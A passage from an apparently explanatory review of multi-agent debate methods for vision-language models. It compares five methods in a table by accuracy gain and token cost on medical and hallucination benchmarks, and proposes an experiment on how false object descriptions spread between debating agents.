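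Even a rule that worked as intended would protect only the answers, not the reasons behind them. In the temporal bone case, restoring the first agent's correct answer would have improved the group's accuracy, but the "surgical clamp" that answer was based on would have stayed in the dialogue.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Step it changes | Main result | Extra cost | Did the test measure false descriptions? |
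|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial messages (Lin and colleagues) | What a debater learns from its opponent | 2 to 3 points more than one model on POPE's hardest setting | Several more calls per question | Only whether the final answer reports an absent object |
| Fixed answers (*UCAgents*) | Who may change an answer | 10 points more than a single-agent vote on PathVQA with GPT-4 | 5 times the tokens of one answer | No, only missed evidence |
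| Dialectic-Med (Lu and Su) | What an objection must be based on | 3 to 9 points more than one model on medical images | 3.8 times the tokens of one answer with GPT-4o | Yes, in the final explanation |
| DART | What happens after a disagreement | Half a point more than debate with a vote | Running the tools | No |
| DREAM (Nguyen and colleagues) | Image resolution, and which answers reach the judge | 1.5 to 3.2 points more than ordinary debate with four models | 1.45 times the tokens of ordinary debate | No |

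The results and resource use in the table are measured against different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For example, DREAM's factor of 1.45 is relative to a debate in which three agents already answer three times each. Dialectic-Med's factor of 3.8 is relative to a single answer, so its debate may well use fewer resources than DREAM's.

None of these tests followed a false description from one agent to the next. To test whether a rule limits the spread, researchers could plant the same false description in one agent's first message, run the debate with and without the rule, and count how many other agents repeat it. They would also have to plant a true description that the other agents had missed, because a rule that stopped both from spreading would only have made the agents less likely to accept one another's descriptions.
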